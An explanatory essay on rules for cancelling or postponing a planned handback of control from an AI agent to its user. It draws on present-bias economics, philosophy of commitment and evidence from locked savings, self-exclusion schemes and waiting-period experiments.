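# Rules for cancelling a plan to take control back from an AI: waiting periods, friction and third-party consent

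## What a handback plan is and why people cancel one

A handback plan is an advance instruction that returns control of a task from an AI to the person it works for, on a set date or when a set condition is met. That person, called the principal, has the right to take control back. Someone might make such a plan because they want help through a busy spring but want to run their own affairs by summer, or because they worry that after a year of delegating a task they will have forgotten how to do it.

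When the date arrives, the principal may have second thoughts. An override is a later decision to cancel or postpone the handback, which leaves the AI in control. The override rule sets the conditions an override must meet before it takes effect. The loosest rule lets the principal cancel with a single tap, and the strictest doesn't let them cancel at all before the date. Other rules might impose a waiting period, make cancelling laborious, require the principal to give reasons, require a trusted person's consent, or allow changes only when the principal is calm. Savings accounts, bans that gamblers request on themselves, phone limits and psychiatric directives already use versions of these rules, and their results are the best available guide to what would work for AI handbacks.

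Suppose that in January Maya lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) manage her household finances. The agent pays her bills, keeps track of subscriptions and chases refunds. She tells it to return control on 1 June. To take over, she will have to spend an unpleasant evening reading through five months of transactions, changing passwords and relearning when each bill is due. The benefits come afterwards. She will know where her money goes, catch mistakes, and be able to manage if the service fails or its price goes up. On 1 June she gets a message that the handback is due, with a button that lets the agent carry on.

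### What people can delegate in late 2026

Much of Maya's arrangement is already on sale. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes them as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities", such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. Meta had launched a rival agent, Muse, in September. It can fill out forms and negotiate for its user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects such agents to work around the clock on people's finances and home management.

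The limits are tightest on moving money. When OpenAI released personal finance tools in May, Quartz (2026) reported that ChatGPT could read accounts at more than 12,000 institutions but could not transfer anything. In November the company added a way for agents to pay, with a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explained that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, though the goal is for agents to have more control eventually. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that by December Dots could also sign in to websites through a password manager.

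Some banks, however, have detected personal agents operating in customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, and Barmann (2026), in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*, reported that banks were rewriting their terms of service to ban them. An agent that pays all of Maya's bills unsupervised therefore still does somewhat more than these products and many banks allow. But approving each payment with a fingerprint would not put her back in control, because the agent would still decide which bills need attention and what to do about them, and she means to resume that work herself.

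### Taking control back early is always free

Override rules apply only to changes that leave the AI in charge for longer than planned. If Maya plans to take control back on 1 June, she can move the date to 1 May, or take control immediately in March, without giving reasons or asking anyone. Moving the date to 8 June is an override.

People can also take control back on impulse. Maya might do it in anger over one mistaken payment and lose an arrangement that was serving her well. But she would then have some extra chores, which she could delegate again whenever she liked. Cancelling the handback is riskier because the AI stays in charge and nothing may prompt her to reconsider. A delay on early handback would also keep an AI in control of someone's affairs against their present wishes, which a safeguard meant to protect that person's control should never do.

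### Present bias

Economists' standard account of why Maya might want the handback in January and cancel it in June starts from present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrated it in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on 1 April and eight hours of it on 15 April. They suggested that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but that on the morning of 1 April most people would be inclined to put the work off, even though it would then take an extra hour.

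The usual mathematical form has two parameters, beta (β) and delta (δ). As Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set it out, a person values a stream of good and bad experiences at

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is the experience of the present period, u₁ that of the next period, and so on. Delta is ordinary patience. It discounts each further period by the same proportion, and estimates usually put it close to 1. Beta applies once, to everything that is not now. If beta is 1, the person has no present bias. If beta is 0.5, anything later counts for half as much as it would if it happened today.

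Suppose that taking over costs Maya 10 on the day and brings her 16 later, and that her beta is 0.5 and her delta 1. A week before the handback, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, so she halves both:

0.5 × (16 − 10) = +3

She wants the handback to happen. On 1 June the cost has arrived and only the benefit is still halved:

−10 + 0.5 × 16 = −10 + 8 = −2

Now she would rather cancel, though she has learned nothing new about her finances or the agent. This reversal happens whenever the benefit is larger than the cost and the cost is larger than beta times the benefit, here 16 > 10 > 8. Ericson and Laibson derive the same condition for a person who plans to exercise tomorrow but then naps instead.

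Maya can postpone the handback instead of cancelling it. Suppose each week of delay lowers the benefit by 1, because unwanted subscriptions renew and she forgets details of the accounts. On 1 June, a handback on 8 June looks worth 0.5 × (15 − 10) = +2.5, which is better than taking over today (−2) or cancelling for good (0). So she postpones, intending to take over in a week. On 8 June she faces the same kind of choice again.

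| Date | Benefit if she takes over that day | Value to her of taking over that day | Value to her of postponing by a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 16 | −2 | +2.5 |
| 8 June | 15 | −2.5 | +2 |
| 15 June | 14 | −3 | +1.5 |
| 22 June | 13 | −3.5 | +1 |
| 29 June | 12 | −4 | +0.5 |
| 6 July | 11 | −4.5 | 0 |

By 6 July another week's delay would leave a handback with no net benefit, so she no longer has a reason to plan one. While the plan was still worth something, she never decided that the AI should stay in charge, yet she has lost all of that value.

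### Naive and sophisticated people

The table describes a naive Maya, who does not foresee her own present bias. Each week she believes she will do the chore the next week. A sophisticated person foresees the bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin compared the two types using an example in which a person must write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. With beta at one half, a naive person puts it off three times and misses the best one. A sophisticated person writes it on the second Saturday, knowing that they would otherwise put it off until the last.

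In that story a deadline eventually forces the work. Maya has no deadline if she can cancel freely, and with a beta of 0.5, foresight alone does not make her carry out the plan. On 1 June a sophisticated Maya knows that she will be no more willing on 8 June or 15 June, so she compares −2 with 0 and cancels immediately. In January, however, she can foresee that the plan will fail on its own, which gives her a reason to attach an override rule to it, while a naive Maya sees no need for one.

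The two types differ more clearly when the bias is milder. Laibson, in *Why don’t present-biased agents make commitments?*, used a beta of 0.7, based on typical estimates. At that value, taking over on 1 June is worth −10 + 0.7 × 16 = +1.2, so even on the day Maya prefers taking over to cancelling. If she is naive, she still postpones because next week looks better (0.7 × 5 = +3.5), and she keeps doing so until the benefit has gone. If she is sophisticated, she postpones once and takes over on 8 June. She knows that by 15 June taking over will look slightly worse than cancelling (−0.2), so 8 June is her last chance.

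Most people probably fall between the types. O'Donoghue and Rabin saw elements of both in how people anticipate their own behavior, and Laibson doubted that many people are completely naive. Partial foresight may help explain why few people seek out commitment devices, which are arrangements that restrict or penalise their own later choices.

It is less certain how much foresight speeds people up in practice. Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, sorted participants in an experiment into sophisticated and naive types and had them do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Preference reversals are better established. Ericson and Laibson count them, along with procrastination and naivety, among the well-documented regularities in how people choose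 over time. The case for an override rule depends mainly on preference reversals.

### Good and bad reasons for an override

Present bias is only one reason why Maya might press the button on 1 June. An override can come from:

- **Impulse.** She is tired, the evening's work looks awful, and the button is right there.
- **New information.** She has learned that she will move abroad in July and close most of the accounts, so taking them over now would bring her little.
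- **Emergency.** Her mother went into hospital the day before.
- **Changed values.** After five months without the bills, she has found that she does not care about running her own finances and would rather spend the time on something else.
- **Pressure from others.** Her partner likes things as they are and has been telling her for weeks that she will only make a mess of it.

One way to separate these is to ask what Maya would have wanted in January if she had known everything about the situation on 1 June. Ericson and Laibson define consistent preferences in a similar way, by comparing what a person wants under given circumstances at two different times. A twisted ankle is one of their examples of a circumstance. Someone who planned to exercise but stays home with one has not been inconsistent, because the original plan would have allowed for the injury. By the same reasoning, the move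 abroad and the hospital are good reasons for an override, because Maya would have accepted them in January. She would not have accepted a tired evening, because she knew about tired evenings when she made the plan.

This test works less well when Maya's values have changed. In January she might have objected to the override because she still cared about running her own finances. A better test is whether she would still want to cancel if the handback were far off. Suppose control is now worth only 8 to her. A handback three months away is then worth 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1, so she would cancel it today even with no chore coming up soon. If present bias were the cause, the handback would seem worthwhile again once its date moved further away. A wish to cancel that comes from her partner's pressure can also pass this second test if the pressure continues, but pressure is still a poor reason for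 Maya to give up control. In that case, the test is whether she would make the same choice if left alone.

### The two errors

An override rule can fail by allowing an override made on impulse rather than for a good reason (a wrongful release), or by blocking or delaying one made for a good reason (a wrongful hold). A sound rule makes wrongful releases much rarer without making wrongful holds much more common.

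Measuring either error requires deciding which of Maya's preferences should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin used what they called the "long-run perspective", which is how a person would judge the options from an earlier point, when there is nothing to decide and all later periods count equally. From that perspective the handback is worth 16 − 10 = 6, and a wrongful release loses all of it. A wrongful hold can do more harm. Suppose Maya's mother is in hospital, so the burden of taking over on 1 June is 20 instead of 10. A rule that forced the handback through would leave Maya with 16 − 20 = −4. If she could have waited a week, until the crisis had passed and the burden was back to 10, she would have had 15 − 10 = 5, so the rule leaves her 9 worse off.

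In Laibson's model, a person has one task to do, and the effort it takes varies at random from day to day. Nobody else can observe how hard the task is that day, so no contract can make an exception for bad days. In his illustration, the task takes effort worth $20 on average, with a standard deviation of about $11.55, and delay costs $5 a day, or $1,825 over a year. Even a person with a beta of 0.7 who fully understands their own present bias prefers to stay free and procrastinate somewhat, because a binding deadline might fall on a bad day, and a fixed deadline is worth less the more the effort varies.

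Not all economists would treat the long-run perspective as decisive. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased", because "bias" implies in advance that the behavior is a mistake. They describe other models that produce similar choices. In one, resisting temptation is unpleasant, and that in itself makes the person worse off. In another, people discount the future because promised rewards sometimes fail to arrive. If Maya has reason to doubt that the benefits of taking over will come, cancelling may be sensible.

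Because cancellations can have such different causes, their number is a poor measure of how well a rule works. A rule that halves them may have prevented the ones Maya makes on evenings when she is tired, or the ones she makes because of a hospital visit. No rule can act on her motives directly, since only she can observe them and even she may misread them. A rule can only require something, such as a delay, some effort or another person's opinion, that is more likely to stop impulsive cancellations than well-founded ones.

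## The two simplest rules: cancel at any time, or not before a set date

Nobody has to judge Maya's reasons if she can cancel at any time, or if a hard lock prevents her from cancelling before a set date. If she can cancel at any time, nothing stops her from doing so, whether on impulse or for a good reason. A hard lock prevents both, so she couldn't cancel even if her mother had gone into hospital the day before.

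A lock has to last beyond the handback. If it ended when control returned, Maya could take over the bills at nine o'clock on 1 June and delegate them to the agent again a minute later, without opening a single account. A useful lock might therefore run until 1 July, and the agent would decline to take the bills back during June.

### The case for cancelling at will

The Maya who presses the button in June has to do the evening's work and live with the result. She also knows more than she did in January, when she could only guess what June would be like. The economist Thomas Schelling gave a starker example in his lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). A smoker arranges to pay a penalty if anyone sees him smoking, then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. Nobody can anticipate every such discovery when making a plan.

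A person's values may also change after she makes the plan. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi argues that people continually revise their plans and values, so binding commitments serve their old plans and values at the expense of their new ones. Bagchi considers this fickleness valuable, although it conflicts with other things that matter morally. *How should we treat our future selves?* presents a theory of prudence in which the later self has a "right to an open present", a claim to act on the principles she holds by then.

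Another objection is that an AI should not enforce the plan at all, because the plan exists to keep Maya in charge of her own affairs. If the agent can refuse a clear instruction from a competent adult because of something she told it five months earlier, the agent is deciding which of her instructions counts. This objection has some force, but it would have more if the refusal kept the AI in power. Under a lock, the agent stops paying the bills and has less to do than before. Like a time-locked safe, it also makes no judgement about Maya's state of mind.

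Finally, people may be more willing to start a plan if they can cancel it. Someone who isn't sure in January whether she will want control of her finances back in June loses nothing by setting a date she can cancel, but she might not make a plan at all if it locked her in.

### The case for a hard lock

The main argument for a lock is that people can use any exception to get out of the plan. If Maya wants to cancel in June, she will be as clever as she was when she made the plan, and she will remember its terms. If the agent makes an exception for family emergencies, she may start to see her mother's cold as one. If it asks whether she is sure, she will say yes. Schelling saw that any procedure for backing out has to deal with real emergencies without letting people undo the commitment whenever they like.

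People who foresee this can reasonably want no way to cancel. Schelling described a traveller who would rather not watch the late film in his hotel room but knows that he will want to. He asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. He would gain nothing from a switch that let him reconnect it.

Whether Maya should want the same depends on how strong her present bias is and how likely an emergency is. In the earlier example, a handback on 1 June was worth 6 to her on an ordinary day and −4 in an emergency, judged from the long-run perspective. With a probability p of an emergency on the day, a locked plan is worth on average

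6 × (1 − p) − 4 × p = 6 − 10p

The value of a plan she can cancel at will depends on what she would do when free:

| Maya's present bias | What she does if she can cancel at will | Value to her | A lock is better if the chance of an emergency is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.5 | Cancels, or postpones until no benefit is left | 0 | 60% |
| Beta 0.7, naive | Postpones until no benefit is left | 0 | 60% |
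| Beta 0.7, sophisticated | Takes over on 8 June | 5 | 10% |

The table assumes that any emergency is over within a week. It also leaves out new information and changed values, which would both count against a lock, but it still shows why neither rule suits everyone. A strongly biased Maya should accept a lock even if emergencies are common. If her bias is mild and she understands it, she would accept one only if emergencies were rare, which is close to Laibson's result in his model. The naive Maya in the middle row would gain a lot from a lock, but she doesn't expect to need one.

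### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

A lock enforces Maya's January wishes against her June wishes, so its defenders need a reason to prefer the earlier ones. Schelling began with a case in which it seems obviously right to override what a person wants in the moment. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab knows what is coming and begs them not to do it.

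Schelling at first sided with the sailors too, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he began to doubt what that gratitude proved, since it is easy to be brave about hot irons when you aren't about to be burned. He noticed a similar bias in his views about getting up in the morning, because he wrote only when he was awake and the self that might prefer to stay in bed had no say. He concluded that he could not weigh an hour of extreme pain against the rest of a life, and that in supporting the sailors he was simply siding with one of Ahab's selves against the other.

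His doubt also applies to the long-run perspective, which gives the decision to a Maya who isn't facing the evening's work. Schelling mentioned a proposal by the theorist Jon Elster that would justify giving it to her. Elster suggested that one self typically plans ahead and makes arrangements to constrain the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode, and that this is a reason to treat the planner as the authentic self. The proposal works well if Maya is just tired on 1 June, but badly if she has thought about the coming year and decided that she would rather spend her time on something else, because then the June Maya is planning ahead too.

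American law, as Schelling described it, generally lets a person's later wishes override his earlier ones. A person who checks in to a weight-loss camp cannot legally bind the management to keep him there when he asks to leave. A promise needs a recipient, who can always release the person who made it, so anyone who makes a promise to himself can release himself whenever he likes. Schelling thought this left a gap, because the law already recognizes that being free includes being able to make binding contracts with other people. He imagined a contract that would let a clinic hold a patient who was screaming to get out, once an inspector had checked that he only wanted cigarettes.

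He stopped short of recommending such contracts. People would face emergencies and change their minds, and some might bind themselves in the wrong mood. He worried most about coercion, because employers, judges or spouses could demand a "voluntary" commitment in exchange for something else. He thought the dangers were smallest where the government did not enforce the contract, and a setting in an AI product would meet that condition.

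In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the usual view of the later self's authority and a well-known challenge to it. He wrote that most people believe someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them, whatever those promises say. He compared this to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Maya's locked plan has the same form as the general's first order.

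Parfit's challenge, first set out in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), concerns a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. On Parfit's account, she could plausibly believe that he cannot release her from her promise. She made it to the young man she married, and she sees the cynical man now asking as a different, later self, so the promise is like one made to someone who has since died.

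The story depends on Parfit's view that a person's identity over time consists largely of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can weaken. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepted that view for the sake of argument and used it to object to the story. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away that man's inheritance, because a promise can bind only the self who makes it. Parfit had granted that this principle has some force. Because the young Russian did not yet own the estates, it is hard to defend him by saying that he was disposing of property and making no promise on anyone's behalf. Beck added that the wife would also have changed over twenty years, so her promise might have lapsed. And if the husband kept many of his memories and traits, he might also keep some right to release her.

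Other critics made a Kantian argument that even if Parfit is right about what persons are, people have practical reasons to set his theory aside when deciding what to do. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) argued that these replies fail. But Beck's objection does not depend on a rival theory of persons, and it applies to a lock whether or not Maya has become a different self. Five months without paying bills have not turned her into someone else, so on the usual view she can release the agent from her January instruction. If she had changed enough to count as a different self, the January Maya would have had no right to commit her.

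Parfit did allow for cases where something clouds a person's judgement, such as addiction, severe pain or the song of the Sirens. An evening's tiredness is much milder than any of these. Schelling was also cautious about procrastination. He observed that some good intentions fail because the person was never very serious about them, and that people who could bind themselves to a programme might find it boring and regret it.

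Psychiatrists face this problem with Ulysses contracts, in which a patient authorises doctors to detain or treat them later, even if they object at the time. Some of these contracts apply only once the patient has lost the capacity to decide, but Maya's case is closer to that of a patient who still has it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients in Sweden who ask for compulsory hospital care because they fear they will give in to suicidal impulses if free to leave. People with the disorder have rapidly changing emotions and self-destructive urges, but psychiatrists generally consider them competent to decide about treatment.

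Supporters of such contracts argue that the patient has chosen the paternalism herself. Lundahl and colleagues reply that staff still have to override a person who is probably competent and has changed her mind. Supporters also argue that the contract expresses what the patient really wants, while the later impulse does not. Lundahl and colleagues think this assumes its conclusion. They argue that people's values change, and that a changed desire can be as authentic as the one it replaced. They suspect that observers call a desire inauthentic because they dislike its consequences.

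Part of their case does not apply to Maya. Compulsory care can involve physical restraint and forced medication, and its benefits for these patients are uncertain, so Lundahl and colleagues limit their conclusion to this one diagnosis. A lock on Maya's handback would leave her with an evening's work and a month of chores, and she could still pay a bookkeeper or ask her partner to do it. Overruling her would be much less serious than detaining a patient, but that does not give the January Maya any higher standing. The better defence of a lock is that it is likely to do more good than harm, which is most plausible when the lock is short and easy to live with.

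### A field study of free switching

The case for a lock would be strong if people always abandoned limits they could freely remove. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three versions of an app for watching YouTube videos. Explore showed an endless feed of recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened on a search bar, hid recommendations unless the user turned them on, and had no autoplay. Switch let people move between the other two whenever they liked.

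The participants were 46 Americans who were already trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to start within a month. Each used each version for a week and rated individual sessions from 1 to 7.

| Median result | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of use in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

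People with the Switch version changed modes a median of 8.5 times during the week instead of settling into the more tempting one. They often had sensible reasons for switching. One participant used Focus for practical searches such as "flat tire" and Explore for entertainment. Many began in Focus, found the video they wanted, and then turned on Explore to see related ones.

The results are encouraging for easy exit, but should be discounted somewhat. Switch scored significantly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. Participants also always used Switch last, after a week each with Focus and Explore, so practice may account for part of its lead. Explore recommended the most popular videos in the country without personalizing them, so its recommendations were probably less tempting than YouTube's own. The ratings also can't show how many of the switches were impulsive.

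Lukoff and colleagues believe that Switch worked because it kept distractions out of sight until people went looking for them. Maya's handback message instead shows her the button when the chore is due. Her decision also lasts much longer. A person who switches to Explore can switch back a minute later, while an override leaves the agent in charge for weeks or months. The study shows that people can keep to a limit they are free to remove when the choices are small and frequent, but this may not apply to a single decision about who runs the household finances.

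Lukoff and colleagues note that users often get round Apple's time limits on phone use by tapping "Ignore Limit", but that people often find software with no override so frustrating that they abandon it.

### Evidence from locked savings

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports the best-known trial of a lock, a savings account at a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers could not withdraw money until a month they had chosen or until their savings reached an amount they had set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its main attraction. Of the 710 randomly chosen clients who were offered it, 202 (28%) opened one; 140 chose a date and 62 an amount.

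After twelve months, average savings among clients assigned to the offer, including those who turned the account down, had risen by 411 pesos relative to the control group, an increase of 81 percentage points on what they had held before. That was only about $8, or 2.7% of a month's household income. The restriction may not explain the whole increase, because the bank also had clients write down a specific goal, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that labelling money for a purpose can itself encourage saving.

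A survey asked people to choose between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Women whose answers suggested present bias, meaning more impatience about the near future than about the distant future, were more likely to open an account. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant. This supports the idea that some people want a lock because they foresee their own impatience.

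Clients could withdraw early if they documented a medical emergency with a hospital bill, a death in the family with a death certificate, or a move away with confirmation from a local official. Ashraf and colleagues reported that nobody had used these exceptions in the first six months. This is evidence against the claim that people will use any exception to escape a commitment, at least when the exception is narrow and someone outside the bank has to supply the proof. It is weaker evidence that the rule helped people in trouble, because some who needed their money may have found the paperwork too difficult. Documents like these could cover Maya's mother or her move abroad, but not a change in her values.

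Some savers seem to want stricter terms than they have to accept. Beshears and colleagues (2020) tested savings accounts with several strengths of commitment in the United States. *Loose knots* (Karlan and Linden, 2025) reports that the accounts with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted more deposits. If people had cared only about being able to reach their money, those accounts should have attracted fewer. These savers resemble the traveller who asks for a room without a television. But deposits show what people want when they make the commitment, not whether they are still glad of it when they need the cash. *When Commitment Fails* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2014) describes another Philippine savings product, where many customers fell behind on their plans and paid penalties they had chosen themselves.

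Karlan and Linden's own trial shows that strictness can also put people off. It covered 136 primary schools in Uganda. In 78 of them, pupils could pay into a savings account through their school. Half of these schools returned the savings as cash, and the other half as a voucher that pupils could spend only on school supplies and services. The remaining 58 schools had no scheme. Pupils saved significantly more in the cash schools. Where the researchers also held meetings for parents, pupils in the cash schools had more school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests. There was no such improvement in the voucher schools.

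Both groups in this trial had to wait until the end of term for their money, so it did not compare a lock with free exit. The rules differed only in what pupils could do with the money afterwards. Together with the American result, the trial suggests that people may accept a fixed date more readily than a restriction on what they do afterwards, though the savers and settings were too different for much confidence. A lock on Maya's handback would be the more acceptable kind if it only stopped the agent from resuming and left her free to run her finances as she pleased.

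### GAMSTOP: a lock in everyday use

GAMSTOP is a free service through which people in Great Britain can ban themselves from online gambling. Since March 2020, every business with a British licence for online or other remote gambling has had to take part. Under GAMSTOP's *Terms of Use* (2026), updated on 20 May, a person chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and cannot end the ban before that period is over. The terms make no exception for emergencies. Someone who picks five years can also choose automatic renewal, which starts another five-year period up to four times. They can turn renewal off only in the last six months of a period.

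The ban does not stop when the minimum period ends, and GAMSTOP does not notify the person. To gamble again, they have to contact the service and wait at least 24 hours. If they do nothing, the ban continues for up to seven more years and then lapses. Similarly, under the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion*, a code of good practice for gambling businesses' own bans, customers should be able to start a ban immediately but should have to wait a day before returning. The business does not have to judge whether returning is a good idea.

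A lock with no exceptions suits gambling because being wrongly kept from betting usually does little harm. People can urgently need their savings when a relative falls ill or dies, which is why the Philippine bank made exceptions for illness and death. Maya's handback is more like the savings account, since a hospital visit can make 1 June a very bad day to take over the bills. If she wants a lock, she has good reason to add a few narrow exceptions like the bank's.

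GAMSTOP also covers all licensed operators, though according to its terms it cannot block those outside the scheme. An AI company's lock would cover only that company's agents. If Maya's agent refused to take the bills back during June, she could sign up for a competitor's agent instead. That would take longer than tapping a button, because she would have to connect her accounts and explain her bills again, but it would spare her most of the work she was trying to avoid.

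The scheme's rule for what happens after the minimum period would be easier to adopt. When Maya's lock ended on 1 July, she would keep paying the bills herself until she asked the agent to resume. By then she would have a month's experience of doing so.

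## Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, Maya can change any part of her plan or cancel it, but each change takes effect only after the wait. If the wait is a week, she can stop the 1 June handback by asking on or before 25 May. If she asks on 1 June, control returns to her that day as planned, and the agent takes over the bills again on 8 June.

Relying on delay alone is attractive because it requires so little. Maya needs no documents or permission, and nobody has to judge her reasons. If she still wants to cancel after a week, she can. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, Grossmann (2025) classes waiting periods as soft paternalism because they leave every option open, but points out that they delay everyone, including people who had already thought carefully.

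People who write rules may not treat a wait as a substitute for stricter limits, though. Grossmann asked members of the American public to set rules for someone playing a risky game with 25 boxes. Each box the player opened earned $20, except one, which wiped out all the winnings. All the rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and some could also make the player wait a day before deciding. The caps were no looser when people could impose a wait, or even when they did. A company that added a waiting period to a lock might likewise keep the lock, and Maya would face the drawbacks of both.

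### What a week's notice does for Maya

As in the earlier example, Maya values the handback at +3 a week ahead. That is more than the +2.5 she would get from postponing it by a week, so on 25 May she leaves the plan alone. On 1 June she would gladly press the button, but it can no longer stop that day's handback. If we assume for now that she deals with the bills once they are hers again, she comes out 6 ahead from the long-run perspective.

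A hard lock would also give her 6, but it would hold her to the plan even if her circumstances had changed by late May. With a week's notice, she can still cancel if she learns she is moving abroad or no longer cares about running her own finances, because she will want to cancel for those reasons even when the chore is a week away. A waiting period therefore applies the earlier test of a distant handback without anyone having to ask. Like that test, it does not protect her if her partner keeps pressuring her for more than a week.

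The main cost comes from sudden emergencies. Earlier, a hospital visit raised the burden of taking over from 10 to 20. Suppose this one is worse and raises it to 30. If Maya's mother goes into hospital on 31 May, it is too late to give notice, and the handback leaves Maya with 16 − 30 = −14. If p is the probability of such an emergency, the plan is worth on average

6 × (1 − p) − 14 × p = 6 − 20p

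If Maya could cancel freely, the plan would be worth 0, because with a beta of 0.5 she would abandon it with or without an emergency. The waiting period is therefore better when p is below 30%. With a milder bias (a beta of 0.7) and a good understanding of it, she would take over on 8 June without any rule and gain 5, so she should accept the wait only if p is below 5%.

These figures count only the emergencies that come too late for her to give notice. Under a lock, the ones she saw coming would hurt her as well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 1 June will be a terrible day, but half the time she will know by 25 May, perhaps because the hospital has set a date for an operation. A lock is then worth 6 − 20 × 0.2 = 2. With a week's notice she can move the handback to 8 June in the cases she foresees, and if the trouble is over by then, she gains 5 instead of losing 14:

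0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × 14 = 3.9

### Distance from the chore and time to think

In this calculation, the wait works only by putting time between the decision and the chore. A real wait also gives people time to think. The beta-delta model leaves out this effect because the people in it already know what everything is worth to them.

In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) separated the two effects. They recruited 122 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid each $20 for about three hours. Participants counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table. They decided how to divide the tables between two one-hour work periods, and postponing work usually meant doing more of it. In one version, they could do 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or a mixture. Doing the work early did not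 end the session sooner.

Imas and colleagues put participants into four groups, which faced the same options on different timetables.

| Group | Order of events | Average number of tables put in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Hear the options and choose; work | 30.4 |
| Commit | Hear the options and choose; wait an hour; work | 31.6 |
| Waiting Period | Hear the options; wait an hour; choose; work | 35.4 |
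| Delay Control | Wait an hour; hear the options and choose; work | 29.1 |

Making participants wait an hour between hearing the options and choosing raised the amount of early work by 17%. The share of choices that put all the work in the first period rose from 46% to 73%. An hour's wait before hearing the options had no significant effect, so getting used to waiting does not explain the increase.

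Present bias alone cannot explain this. When the hour was up, people in the Waiting Period group had to choose between working now and working later, as the Immediate group did, and a person with the same beta should make the same choice. Nor does it help to suppose that they stuck to a plan made at the start, while the work was still an hour away. The Commit group, whose early choices were binding, should then have assigned at least as much work to the first period, but it assigned significantly less. Imas and colleagues conclude that the hour gave people a chance to imagine how each option would feel, which made the later, larger workload more real to them.

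For Maya, giving notice a week ahead with no further step resembles the Commit condition, which had little effect. But the participants were only slightly present-biased, with an estimated beta of 0.91, and someone with a beta of 0.5 has much more to gain from deciding in advance. The Delay Control result also suggests that the agent should send Maya the list of bills and the likely hours of work at the start of the week, because she can only think about the handback during the wait if she knows what it involves.

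Imas and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 72 people in a laboratory, where they banned phones and kept participants from talking. The wait raised early work by 14%. It did not improve participants' scores on trick questions they had not seen beforehand, which suggests that they had been thinking about this particular choice and had not become more careful in general.

The third study took place at a small grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 258 customers each received a coupon for flour. Some could exchange it that day for one bag, and its value rose by a bag a day to a maximum of five. For the others, the same schedule started a day later. Of the customers who could use the coupon at once, 25% took a single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9% of those who had to wait.

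This result is harder to interpret because customers who could redeem the coupon at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back, and some may have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Adjusting for how far people lived from the shop and how much they trusted others made no difference, but the researchers still treat the study as a supplement to the controlled experiments. The wait also did not make everyone hold out longer. Among customers who passed up their first chance to redeem the coupon, those who had had to wait cashed in 0.73 days sooner on average, mostly for four bags. The researchers attribute this to selection, since anyone who resists an immediate offer is probably patient to begin with.

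Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, found a larger effect over a longer wait. They offered American students a choice between a lottery prize of $50 and one of $55 paid 20 days later.

| When the prizes were due | Share choosing $55 |
|---|---|
| In 3 or 23 days | 31% |
| In 30 or 50 days | 56% |
| In 30 or 50 days, but students chose after 27 days had passed | 86% |

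When they chose, students in the last row were as close in time to the money as those in the first row, but they were far more patient. They were also more patient than students who chose when both prizes were a month or more away, so here too, waiting before choosing increased patience more than putting the prizes further off did.

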